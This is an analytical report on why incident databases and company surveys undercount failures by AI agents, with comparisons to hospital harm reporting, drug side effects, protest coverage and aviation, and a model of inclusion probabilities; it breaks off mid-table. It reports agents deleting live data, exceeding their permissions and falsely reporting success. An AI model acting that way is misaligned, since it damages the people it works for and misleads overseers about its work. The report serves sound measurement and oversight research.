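The 92 failures without an attacker include agents that ran destructive commands or published something nobody had asked them to publish, and physical machines that misjudged their surroundings. In 82 of them, the AI system itself took the harmful action. In the other ten it had a different role, such as giving output that a person then acted on. Only 38 of the 82 involved generative AI, the technology behind coding agents and office assistants. A search of 17 kinds of source found these 38 records of this kind of misbehaviour over almost five years, while the search on X found 698 incidents in five months. The figures are not directly comparable, because Kumar and colleagues looked for documented events with consequences or a concrete security problem, and a screenshot of a disobedient chatbot would often not qualify.

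Of the 38 failures, 34 caused real harm, again probably because near misses rarely become public. But security researchers gain credit for publishing weaknesses that nobody has exploited, and many software companies have a procedure for announcing them. This helps explain why the last two classes have so many records.

Kumar and colleagues show that a few publishers strongly affect such figures. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action, with or without an attacker, 81 (24%) involved real harm. One independent research site supplied 75 of these records, none with real harm, and excluding it raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten websites that supplied the most records raises it to 40% (67 of 166).

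Those ten websites supplied half the records but only 14 of the 81 cases with real harm. Without their reports, agents would look more dangerous in the registry, even if they behaved the same. Kumar and colleagues do not present 40% as a corrected figure, because the remaining publishers also choose what to release. They write that "counts track who publishes" and advise against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail. They also searched mainly in English, and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could have influenced what they collected and how they classified it.

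Both projects find events that the news overlooks, but only if somebody has published them. The registry could include the insurer's blog post if the search found it, which is less likely for a post in Czech. The search on X would miss the blog post. It could find the deletion if the analyst posted a screenshot of the agent's false report with a short, astonished comment about AI, but she would be sharing details of her employer's claims database and might lose her job.

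## What companies say when surveyed

The insurer's analyst might lose her job over a screenshot, but she or the head of security could tell a survey firm about the deletion at little risk, because published results don't name participating companies. Surveys can therefore pick up events that no company has disclosed and no journalist has covered. But respondents can report only what somebody at their company noticed, traced to an AI system, and recorded or remembered.

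Two surveys running in January 2026 produced very different results. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security in cloud computing, reported that 65% of respondents had experienced at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), by the consultancy McKinsey, reported that about 8% of organisations had experienced an AI-related incident of any kind. Stanford HAI, the Stanford University institute that ran the second survey with McKinsey, breaks the answers down further in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

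Most other surveys from 2026 give figures above half. TechInformed describes one by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* covers one by Check Point, and Market Business News covers one that the polling company Censuswide ran for IBM. Help Net Security and ITPro report the Trellix and ServiceNow results. In a separate study with the research firm Oxford Economics, IBM (2026) asked companies how many incidents they had.

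| Survey | Sponsor's business | Respondents | Date | Asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey and Stanford HAI | Consulting (McKinsey) | About 500 organisations, answering through people who handle AI governance, risk or investment | December 2025 to January 2026 | AI incidents | 8% yes, 87% no, 5% unknown |
| Check Point | Security products | 1,042 security and IT professionals | Published May 2026 | AI-related security incidents | 54% yes, 24% could not tell |
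| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | Tools for finding and controlling AI agents | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | Incidents related to AI agents | 65% yes |
| EMA for Cequence Security | Protection for applications and AI agents | 202 IT and security leaders, 1,000 or more employees | Published August 2026 | Agents acting outside their scope or access | 65% yes (29% with measurable impact, 36% near misses) |
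| Censuswide for IBM | AI technology and consulting | 3,221 executives, 1,000 or more employees | September 2026 | AI-related incidents that reached the board or senior leaders | 80% yes |
| ServiceNow | Business software | UK cybersecurity leaders (ITPro gives no number) | Second half of 2026 | Agent-related security incidents | 88% yes |
| Trellix | Security software | 600 chief information security officers, over 1,000 employees | Second half of 2026 | Insider incidents linked to an agent or other autonomous system | 95% yes |
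| IBM with Oxford Economics | AI technology and consulting | 2,000 senior technology executives | January to April 2026 | Agent incidents that a person had to correct | Average of 54 per organisation |

### What counts as an incident

If the insurer's head of security knew everything about the deleted claims table, he would report a near miss to EMA. For IBM's study with Oxford Economics, he would add one incident to the year's total, because an employee had to restore the table. He would probably answer no to McKinsey, because that survey used the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm. He would also answer no to Censuswide, because the deletion never reached the board.

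Check Point's question is the least related to misbehaviour by agents. Its three categories of incident were unauthorised use of AI (41%), AI-generated content used in an attack (37%) and sensitive data leaked to or through AI services (32%). The first would include an employee pasting a contract into an unapproved chatbot, and the second a criminal using AI to imitate the finance director's voice, even if the company has no AI of its own. The 54% is therefore a poor measure of how often agents exceed their instructions.

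In Trellix's survey on insider incidents, 78% of respondents counted AI agents and machine identities as part of insider risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* reports a lower figure from a survey by DTEX, another security company, in which only 19% of security staff classified agents as equivalent to human insiders. Trellix also counted any incident "linked" to an agent, and Help Net Security points out that the resulting 95% figure doesn't show how many incidents were serious.

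Three surveys covered something close to whether agents misbehave. One produced EMA's 65% figure. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, this one for the agent-security company Zenity, 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. In the third, mentioned by ITPro, nearly half of the security firm Salt Labs' respondents had seen an agent do something unintended or unauthorised. These results vary much less than the full set in the table. They support the view that agents have exceeded their permissions at many large companies that use them, although security vendors paid for all three surveys.

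Small differences in the question can still change the results. In the Zenity survey, 47% reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year, compared with 65% who reported an agent-related incident in the Token Security survey. The same organisation ran both surveys, and according to the news site Claw Times, it collected 445 responses to the Zenity survey in September and November 2025. With samples of this size, chance alone is unlikely to produce an 18 percentage point gap. Agent incidents may have become more common within a few months, or respondents may have left out operational failures when asked about security incidents.

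### Who answers and who pays

Most of the respondents work in security or IT at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Companies of that size can run many agents, and their security teams look for problems. TechInformed reports that 71% of the organisations had their headquarters in North America. EMA surveyed only organisations that were deploying agents or, as Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* states, evaluating them, so EMA's 65% figure does not describe businesses in general.

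Respondents' jobs may explain part of the difference between 65% and 8%. Security staff see alerts and failed logins, while the people who oversee AI governance or investment may hear only about events that others report to them. But seniority cannot be the whole explanation, because Censuswide also surveyed senior people, and 80% of them said an incident had reached the board or senior leadership.

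McKinsey's stricter definition does not fully explain the difference either. The Cloud Security Alliance reported that 35% had lost money because of agent incidents. If that means 35% of the respondents who had an incident, that is about 23% of the whole sample, still nearly three times McKinsey's figure for AI incidents of every kind. Some of the difference must come from who took part, how they understood the questions or how much they knew.

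The sponsors have an interest in high figures. Token Security sells software that finds unknown agents. It paid for a survey about them and helped write the questions, although the alliance's own researchers analysed the answers. McKinsey advises companies on AI and recommends investing in AI governance, so it might also win work from an alarming result. It published a low figure anyway, which makes deliberate exaggeration less of a concern. Nobody can tell from these surveys how much sponsorship raised the other results, because the questions and respondents also differ.

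Sponsors can also make a result look worse when they present it. Check Point's *AI Adoption Creates Critical Cloud Security Gaps for Enterprises* adds the 54% who reported an incident to the 24% who could not tell, and concludes that over three quarters "have either been hit or cannot determine whether they have". The sentence is accurate, but a hurried reader may remember only that three quarters were hit. If the respondents who gave a definite answer were correct, the share with an incident could be from 54% to 78%.

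### Why a share of companies is not a count of events

A company with one incident and a company with 500 each count once towards a figure such as 65%. The share also depends on how many agents each company runs. In a simple model, every agent has the same chance *p* of causing an incident during the year, independently of the others. A company with *n* agents then has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of at least one incident. With *p* at 1%, the results are:

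| Agents | Chance of at least one incident | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10 |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | 50 |

The agents are equally reliable in every row, yet the share of companies with an incident would rise from a tenth to almost all as companies grew. Between the last two rows, the number of incidents increases fivefold but the percentage hardly changes. In ServiceNow's survey, 38% of the UK firms ran at least 1,000 agents, so its figure of 88% doesn't necessarily mean that their agents were unusually unreliable.

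The same effect could explain Trellix's 95%. Respondents at the 587 companies with an insider incident attributed an average of 28% of incidents to AI or autonomous systems, 43% to careless or accidental actions by people and 29% to deliberate abuse. If each incident had a 28% chance of involving AI, a company with ten incidents in a year would have a 96% chance of at least one AI-related incident. Nearly every company could therefore report one even though people caused most incidents.

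Only two of the surveys covered the number of incidents, and their results differ even more than the percentages do. Stanford HAI reports that among organisations with an incident in 2025, 29% had one or two, 50% had three to five, 13% had six to nine and 8% had ten or more. These organisations averaged about four incidents each, but only 8% of all organisations surveyed had any, so the overall average is roughly one incident for every three organisations. IBM's average of 54 per organisation is about 160 times higher, although IBM counted only incidents involving agents.

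IBM's definition explains some of the gap, because it covers any "unintended and/or harmful occurrence" that a person had to correct, so a wrongly filed document could count. IBM classed 17% of the incidents as high severity because they took more than four hours to contain. That still leaves about nine serious incidents per organisation, more than 25 times the McKinsey average. Few executives can have an exact tally of minor agent errors, so many of the answers were probably estimates, and a few very large ones could have pulled up the average. McKinsey's counts have a different weakness, since 8% of about 500 organisations is only around 40.

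Dividing incidents by agents gives a very rough rate. According to Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI*, IBM's respondents expected an average of 1,661 agents per company by 2027. IBM describes the expected growth as 38%, which implies about 1,200 agents per company now and one incident a year for every 22 agents. But an agent that runs once a month has far fewer chances to go wrong than one that handles a thousand requests a day, and the survey doesn't include the number of tasks.

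A lower incident count in IBM's figures can also be hard to interpret. IBM says organisations that build controls directly into their AI systems have 25% fewer incidents. Those controls may prevent mistakes or correct them automatically. IBM's count excludes mistakes that software corrects, because no person had to correct them, even though the agent misbehaved just as before.

### Agents that nobody knew about

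A company's security staff cannot monitor an agent they don't know exists. In the Token Security survey, 82% of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents during the past year, and 41% said this had happened several times. The agents most often turned up in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on platforms for building assistants and other tools with language models (47%). People outside the company may not see a failure in either place.

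The alliance's headline figure is that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the respondents had already found the agents they were describing. Some companies may have found all of theirs and others none because they never looked, so a careful company could appear worse than a careless one. ServiceNow's figure is much lower, with only 24% of respondents having identified unregistered agents in production that they had not known about. Limiting the question to agents in production may exclude many small scripts and experiments that the alliance's respondents included.

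Even so, the discoveries cast doubt on what companies believe about their own systems. In the alliance's survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident in their view of their agents, and 82% had found agents they hadn't known about, so at least half must be in both groups. Some of these may have become confident because a new tool had just found the missing agents. If the rest reported "no incidents", their answer would cover only the agents they knew about.

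Companies can also lose track of agents after a project ends. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. EMA's respondents said about 30% of their pilot projects had stalled indefinitely or ended. Some of the abandoned agents kept their passwords and access to live systems. If the insurer had dropped its clean-up project in the spring without switching off the agent, the analyst would have had even less reason to suspect the agent in the autumn.

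Many unknown agents may do exactly what an employee set them up to do. The surveys don't report the number of unknown agents per company or compare how often known and unknown agents fail, so the 82% figure cannot show how many incidents companies overlook.

### Near misses, first notice and missing records

EMA separated near misses from events with measurable impact. Of the 202 companies, 72 (35.6%) reported a near miss, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and 29% reported an event with measurable impact. Together they make up the 65% that had seen an agent act out of scope, so each company is counted in only one group. A company that had both would presumably have reported the event with measurable impact, so the number that had a near miss is probably higher than 72.

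By contrast, no respondent to the Token Security survey reported an incident without material business impact. Agents at those companies probably also made mistakes that did no damage. Respondents probably took "incidents" to mean events that did damage, and left out mistakes that a colleague had caught in time. Researchers may need to ask about near misses directly.

The 72 companies' answers are also the clearest survey evidence that public records miss real events. The Agent Incident Registry contains only five failures that involved no attacker and harmed no real party. Some of EMA's respondents may have called a trivial error a near miss, and nobody has checked their answers. But the registry's small count would fairly reflect how often companies catch an agent in time only if most of the 72 were wrong. EMA did not ask for details of each event, so its survey cannot show how many would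 meet a database's definition of an incident.

Seven of EMA's respondents (3.5%) said that a customer or partner was most often the first to report when their company's agents acted out of scope. In the Replit deletion and the break-in at Hugging Face, an outsider spoke publicly before the AI company did. If EMA's figure is even roughly right, the events best known to the public came to light in a way that is unusual for large companies.

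Seven companies are too few for a precise estimate, and even a random sample of 202 would leave a range of about 2% to 7%. The figure also describes each company's usual experience rather than a share of events, so a company that discovered 15 problems itself and heard about five from customers would not be among the seven. Just over a third of respondents knew of no out-of-scope action, and their answers about who notices first may have been guesses.

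Outsiders may also notice few failures because few of the agents deal with them. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* (2026) reports that 56.4% of EMA's respondents used agents for IT help desks and 37.6% for software development, compared with 25.2% for customer support. Customers cannot report the failures of an agent that resets employees' passwords, because they never deal with it. A low share of outside reports does not prove that companies catch most failures themselves, since the survey cannot include failures that nobody noticed.

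Companies' estimates of how fast they notice incidents have the same limit. About 32% of EMA's respondents thought their automated tools would find and stop, within minutes, an agent that had left its scope, while nearly 55% expected to need hours and some manual work. 8% expected to find it at a scheduled review, and 4% only after it had done measurable damage. These answers describe what respondents believe they could do. Trellix's respondents said insider incidents take about seven hours to detect, but they could base that estimate only on incidents they had eventually found.

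Closer monitoring is not always possible. In Trellix's survey, 46% named privacy, legal and compliance limits as a barrier to detection, making these the most commonly named barrier. About 79% said AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. One likely reason is that a log may not show whether a person or an agent used an account. Only 54.5% of EMA's respondents both required a separate identity for every agent and enforced the rule. The insurer did not meet that standard, because its agent shared an account with two older scripts.

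Just over 46% of EMA's respondents could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the previous 30 days. Some of these companies might manage it with a week's work, and others might have most of the record, but an investigator there could still struggle to establish what an agent did last week. A company that can produce the record may also erase it soon afterwards, like the insurer. Only 1% of respondents were unsure whether an agent had ever acted out of scope, so many of those who knew of no such action may have been more certain than their records justified.

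## How large the reporting gap is in medicine, aviation and other fields

A company that has erased its agents' logs cannot find out later what it missed, so even a carefully worded survey will not reveal it. Researchers in older fields avoid this problem by using a record that exists whether or not anyone reports an event. They count the events in that record and check how many also reached the reporting system. In medicine the record is usually the patient's chart, and for street demonstrations it can be a police file.

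### Harm to hospital patients

US hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, must track cases in which medical care harms someone. They rely heavily on staff to report these cases. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the internal watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the Office of Inspector General, tested how well this works.

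The office took a random sample of 780 Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of harm, and physicians reviewed the 420 cases that met at least one warning criterion. They found 302 harmful events, including infections and fatal bleeding from blood-thinning drugs. The office asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained these events. Hospitals answered for 293 of them, and their systems had captured 40, or 14%.

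The true share may be somewhat higher, because about two years had passed and some hospitals may have lost reports or withheld them for fear of liability. For 21 of the 40 captured events, the hospital no longer had the full report.

All 189 hospitals that replied had a general system for reporting harm, so the gap did not come from a lack of forms. Hospital administrators thought that in 62% of the 293 cases staff had not seen the event as reportable. In another 25%, staff usually reported that kind of event but had not done so this time. Most of the administrators' explanations have a parallel in work with AI agents:

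| Why staff did not see the event as reportable | Share of hospital events | Comparable case with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| No perceptible error caused it | 12% | The agent reports success and nothing looks wrong |
| It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% | Staff assume that agents sometimes delete the wrong file |
| It did little harm, or somebody put the harm right | 11% | An analyst restores the table from a backup |
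| It was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% | The ticket form has no category for disobedience |
| It happens often | 8% | The agent ignores the same instruction every week |
| Symptoms appeared after discharge | 5% | Missing claims come to light the following spring |

The percentages apply only to hospitals and reflect what administrators believed their colleagues were thinking. But the insurer's analyst could have had several of these reasons for not filing a report.

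Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events related to catheters, such as infections. A fall is sudden and visible, and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas a catheter infection develops over days and is common enough to seem normal. An AI agent that wipes a live database is more like the fall, and one that gradually fills supplier records with wrong entries is more like the infection. Nursing homes, however, failed to report 43% of falls with major injury, according to a 2025 study listed on the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events* page.

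Classen, Resar and colleagues compared three ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from three large hospitals (*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, 2011). With the Global Trigger Tool, trained reviewers search a chart for triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a medicine or the use of an antidote. A trigger does not prove harm, but reviewers use it to decide where to look, and a physician confirms the result. This method found 354 adverse events. Automated indicators based on discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems found 4.

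The "ten times" in the title therefore fits the comparison with the automated indicators. The chart review found almost 90 times as many events as the staff reports did. But the three counts add up to exactly the study's total of 393, so either no two methods found the same event or the researchers counted each event under only one method. In the second case, staff may have reported more than four events. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the tool, also partly funded the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute. However, these hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety, so their staff might be expected to report more than staff at most hospitals.

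Both studies counted harm broadly, including harm that nobody could have prevented. RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* criticises the inspector general's approach, citing a patient whose pain treatment counted as avoidable harm. Milder treatment might have left the patient in pain, which the patient would also have called harm. If reviewers count too many debatable events, staff will seem to report a smaller share of harm than they do. But the gap remains among the most serious cases. In the 2012 study, staff had reported 2 of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death.

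### From the hospital to the authorities

The HHS Office of Inspector General repeated the study with patients discharged in October 2018, and this time it also tracked whether hospitals reported harm events to states and to CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) gives the numbers at each stage.

| Stage | Events |
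|---|---|
| Harm found in patients' records | 299 |
| Hospital answered questions about the event | 266 |
| Hospital's own systems had captured it | 94 |
| Captured, and rules required a report to CMS or a state | 15 |
| Hospital made the required report | 5 |
| Hospital told an outside body voluntarily | 7 |

According to the hospitals' answers, 12 of the 266 events (about 5%) were reported to an outside body. This figure excludes legally protected confidential reports to patient safety organisations and counts "don't know" as no report. Those 12 events would not necessarily have become public, so a database built on news reports would have recorded even fewer.

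Requiring hospitals to report events did not close the gap. Two of the ten events that hospitals failed to report as required had contributed to patients' deaths. Some hospitals had wrongly concluded that an event did not meet the criteria. One thought a patient had arrived with an infection that had developed during the stay. Others could not establish whether they had reported the event. In the 2008 sample, state rules required hospitals to report 35 events, and they reported three. They had failed to identify most of the 35. A law on AI incidents would have the same weakness if companies did not recognise the incidents it covered.

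Hospitals captured a larger share of patient harm events in 2018 than a decade earlier. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that they missed 49% of events and that another 16% were unclear, which leaves between 35% and 51% captured, compared with 14% before. Part of the increase may come from a broader count, because the later study included other surveillance systems as well as incident reports, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring flagged 40%. Hospitals may have improved more at looking for harm than at persuading staff to report it.

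The definition of harm remained a problem, as staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm. They described these events as known complications or side effects, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### Medicines and the effect of severity

Doctors and other health professionals can report suspected side effects of medicines to national or regional authorities. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared these reports with a more intensive search for side effects. In the median study, 94% of the side effects found by the intensive search had not been reported.

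In the middle half of the estimates, between 82% and 98% of side effects went unreported. At 82%, the authorities hear of 18 side effects in every 100, and at 98% they hear of two, so two medicines with the same number of reports could differ ninefold in how often they harm people.

In general practice, serious side effects were more likely to be reported than minor ones. Across five general practice studies that allowed the comparison, a median of 80% of serious side effects went unreported, compared with 95% of all side effects. But in five hospital studies, the median for serious side effects was still 95%. In 19 studies of particular serious side effects of particular drugs, it was 85%.

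Severity had even less effect on reporting in the studies of patient harm. In 2008, hospital staff reported lasting or severe harm no more often than temporary harm, and the same was true in the 2018 sample. Classen and colleagues found eight events that ended in death, and staff had reported none of them.

One reason may be that a grave outcome does not make its cause easier to recognise. If a patient with sepsis dies after a delayed operation, the staff may see a death from sepsis. Similarly, an insurer that lost a week of claims because of an AI agent would notice the loss but might blame its database software. Severity could still matter more for agents than for patients, because many companies decide which faults to investigate by their business impact. The medical evidence is only a reason to doubt that the worst agent failures are always recorded.

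García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues looked at why health professionals do not report side effects.

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023) cites an earlier review that found a strong link between underreporting and what professionals know and feel about reporting. Companies could teach staff which agent failures to report, as hospitals did with falls.

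### Press coverage of demonstrations

Measuring what news reports miss requires a fuller count from another source. In *Images of protest*, McCarthy, McPhail and Smith (1996) used police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., which covered 1,209 demonstrations in 1982 and 1,856 in 1991. More than half of these had fewer than 25 participants. The researchers checked which ones appeared in The New York Times or The Washington Post, or on three national television networks. Most received no coverage in any of these outlets.

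The best predictors of coverage were a demonstration's size and whether its subject was already prominent in the news. In 1991, for example, a protest about the Gulf War was more likely to be covered than one about a subject journalists were not following. Television coverage seemed to depend more on the news agenda in 1991 than in 1982.

This complicates the idea that the press prefers what is new. An editor who is already running articles about AI agents has a reason to print another, even if the failure is no longer new. Coverage of agent failures could therefore rise after a famous incident without any change in how often agents fail. A small demonstration is also a fair comparison for the insurer's deletion, since few people saw either, although the police had a file on the demonstration.

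*From Protest to Agenda-Building* (Smith, McCarthy and colleagues, 2001) distinguishes this selection bias from description bias, which is bias in how journalists portray the events they do cover. If Amazon is right about its outages, the OECD's entries on them are examples of description bias.

The newer *NSPE and Newspaper Comparisons*, from the National Study of Protest Events, compares a nationally representative sample of US protests with 978 protests that researchers found in four large newspapers. The two sources differ in the types of protest they contain. Adding more newspapers might not remove such a difference if their editors made similar choices.

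### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation has had more success collecting near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

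The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to pass on such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it adds a report to the public database, so people can learn about the event without learning who reported it.

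Pilots also benefit personally from reporting. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, although it may still find that a violation occurred. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots with a recent violation on record. A pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude without a collision therefore has a good reason to report an event that might otherwise have left little trace.

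NASA nevertheless warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report and some groups are more willing than others. More reports about a runway could result from more mistakes there or from a recent safety campaign that reminded pilots to file. The protection can also affect who reports, because a pilot who thinks a controller saw the mistake has more to gain from filing than one who thinks nobody did. NASA treats the number of reports as a minimum for the number of events.

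Wei and Heim propose learning from AI incidents through a similar system, which could collect near misses that no news search would find. But it would need a different incentive, because the insurer's analyst has no licence for a regulator to suspend and is more likely to fear her employer. Either she would need protection from dismissal, or her employer would need protection from penalties and lawsuits. Even a successful system would provide a minimum count and useful descriptions, but not a failure rate.

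### Charts and agent logs

The hospital studies were possible because every patient has a chart, which staff write to guide treatment and support billing, whether or not they think anything has gone wrong. Reviewers could therefore pick patients at random and knew how many they had examined. Hospitals also keep charts for years, so in 2023 it was still possible to use them to answer questions about patients discharged in October 2018. The insurer's agent logs are kept for 30 days, which would not allow such a late check.

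A company that keeps its AI agents' logs may have a more complete record of what happened than any hospital. A patient's chart contains only what a doctor or nurse wrote down, and Classen and colleagues note that researchers who observe care directly find more harm than those who read charts. An agent's log can include every command, its time and its result, and software can search all of it. Reviewers would still need the agent's instructions to tell whether it had misbehaved, and other records to learn what damage followed.

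Companies could also borrow medicine's use of triggers, which are events that suggest something has gone wrong. Doctors rarely give an antidote unless there has been a problem, and the same is true of engineers restoring a live table from a backup. A reviewer who checked every restoration at the insurer would find the deleted claims, even though the ticket listed the cause as "configuration". Other triggers might be a sudden fall in the number of rows or an emergency change to an agent's permissions. This method would miss errors that nobody repaired, so the reviewer would also need to read a random sample of ordinary runs.

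The percentages from medicine cannot replace such a review. Hospital staff have different training, duties and incentives from engineers, and the medical studies counted harm, whereas much misbehaviour by AI agents does no lasting damage. Some companies monitor agents automatically and may record far more than a hospital does, while others do not know which agents they are running. An insurer that compared a year of complete logs with its tickets would learn how much its own staff had failed to report, but another insurer's result might be quite different.

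## Estimating how many events the databases miss

Without such comparisons of logs and tickets, the number of events the databases miss has to be estimated, partly from guesses. A calculation can still show which guesses affect the estimate most and what a small number of entries can rule out.

### Multiplying the six filters

An event becomes an entry only if it passes all six filters, so its inclusion probability, *q*, is the product of six chances:

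*q* = detection × attribution × recording × disclosure × capture × scope

Each chance after the first applies only to events that passed the earlier filters. The chance of recording, for example, is the share of events that leave a lasting record among those that somebody noticed and traced to an agent. The restriction matters because a company that is good at one step is often good at the next. Suppose careful companies notice 90% of failures and record 90% of those, careless companies manage 10% at each step, and both groups have equally many failures. Together they record 41% of all failures. Multiplying the average rates for the two steps, 50% each, would give only 25%.

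Mengesha and colleagues note that the biases at different stages multiply. If each of the six filters let half the events through, fewer than 2% would become entries.

The table uses invented values to compare two kinds of event. In the internal event, an agent deletes company data that a colleague later restores, and in the public event, a chatbot gives a customer a harmful answer.

| Filter | Internal event | Public event |
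|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Attribution | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Recording | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Disclosure | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Capture | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Scope | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Inclusion probability | 0.00072 | 0.146 |
| Events per entry | About 1,400 | About 7 |

The public event is about 200 times as likely to become an entry. Disclosure accounts for a factor of 25, and the other five filters together account for a factor of eight.

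Suppose a database holds 100 entries, of which 95 describe public events and five describe internal ones. Dividing each count by its inclusion probability gives about 650 public events and 6,900 internal ones. Internal events are then 5% of the entries but about 91% of all events. These totals include misbehaviour from any cause, so they do not show how often AI systems scheme.

The estimate is also uncertain because it relies on only five entries. Even if every value in the table were right, chance could produce five entries from as few as 2,300 internal events or as many as 16,200, using the usual 95% range. The internal share would then be between 78% and 96%.

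### Which values rest on data

For most filters there is some evidence about agents, but it measures something slightly different from the value the calculation needs:

| Filter | Nearest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI's monitoring found cases that employees had not reported | The share of all cases that employees miss |
| Attribution | Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of 27% of episodes | How often a company's staff identify the agent |
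| Recording | 46% of EMA's respondents could not easily produce a 30-day record of an agent's actions | The share of noticed failures that staff write down |
| Disclosure | No measurement for internal events | The share of recorded failures that reach the public |
| Capture | The AI Incident Database (AIID) held a small fraction of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X | The exact fraction, and the same figure for company blogs |
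| Scope | The editors' written rules | The share of agent failures that editors accept |

Capture and scope would be the easiest to measure. A researcher could list every agent failure that companies have described on their own websites and look each one up in the databases. The AIID's editors could count how many submissions about agents they reject, a figure the published totals don't include. The database had 1,460 incidents from 5,866 submissions, but editors attach several reports to one incident, so they may have accepted far more than a quarter of what they received.

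The values for detection, attribution and recording are informed guesses. Someone with access to one company's full logs could replace them with measurements for that company.

The value of 0.02 for disclosure is a guess. It happens to be close to the 1.7% of incidents that companies reported in their securities filings, but that figure covers only incidents that were already public. To measure disclosure, a researcher would have to start with companies' private records and count how many of the failures in them became public. The hospital study that did something similar found that about 5% of harmful events reached an outside body, but hospitals have reporting duties that an insurer with a faulty AI agent does not.

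An average disclosure rate can also hide large differences between companies. A rate of 0.02 could mean that every company publishes one failure in 50, or that one company in 50 publishes all of its failures and the rest publish none. In the second case, the entries would describe only the companies that publish, and nobody could tell from them whether agents at the others behaved better or worse.

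### What an empty record can rule out

A database may contain no entries for some kind of internal event, such as an agent deleting insurance claims. How strongly this suggests that such events are rare depends on *q*.

If *N* events occur and each has the same independent chance *q* of becoming an entry, the chance that none does is (1 − *q*)^*N*. The largest *N* that is still compatible with an empty record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

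*N* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *q*) ≈ 3 ÷ *q*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*. With the invented value of 0.00072, the limit is about 4,200 events. An empty database would be surprising if more events than that had occurred, but with 1,000 events it would be empty about half the time. For public events the limit is 19, so an empty database would be good evidence that such events are rare.

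The limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate, because the record would also be empty if no events had happened. It also assumes that events reach the database independently. If most of them happen at a few secretive companies, or if one leak tends to reveal many cases at once, long empty periods become more likely and the real limit is higher. When *q* is zero, there is no limit. The AIID normally excludes actions blocked by a built-in permission check, so its scope value for such an event is close to zero, and any number of blocked deletions would be consistent with the database containing none.

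The next table changes only the disclosure value for internal events and keeps the other invented values as they were.

| Disclosure | Events per entry | Internal share of events if 5 of 100 entries are internal | Limit with no entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 13,900 | 99% | 42,000 |
| 0.02 | 1,400 | 91% | 4,200 |
| 0.2 | 140 | 52% | 420 |
| 1 | 28 | 18% | 80 |

If companies publish one recorded failure in five instead of one in 50, internal events drop from nine tenths of the total to about half, and at higher publication rates they become a minority. The claim that most failures are internal therefore depends on the publication rate, which nobody has measured. The last row shows that even if companies published every failure they had recorded and traced to an agent, the other filters would leave only one event in 28 in the database.

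When the plausible values for an estimate differ by more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate, and they regard declining to give one as a legitimate finding. Disclosure values from 0.002 to 0.2 already produce a hundredfold range, and any doubt about the other filters widens it. By their rule, nobody should currently publish an estimate of the total number of internal events.

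A minimum is easier to defend. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with some duplicates probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, because so many incidents go unreported. But for internal events, a minimum of five is of little use if the true number could be 700 or 70,000.

### Why a trend can point the wrong way

People who distrust the totals may still trust the direction, and conclude from a fall in entries that failures have become rarer. In this example, which uses the same invented inclusion probabilities, events double while entries fall:

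| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Public events | 500 | 400 |
| Internal events | 500 | 1,600 |
| All events | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected entries from public events | 72.9 | 58.3 |
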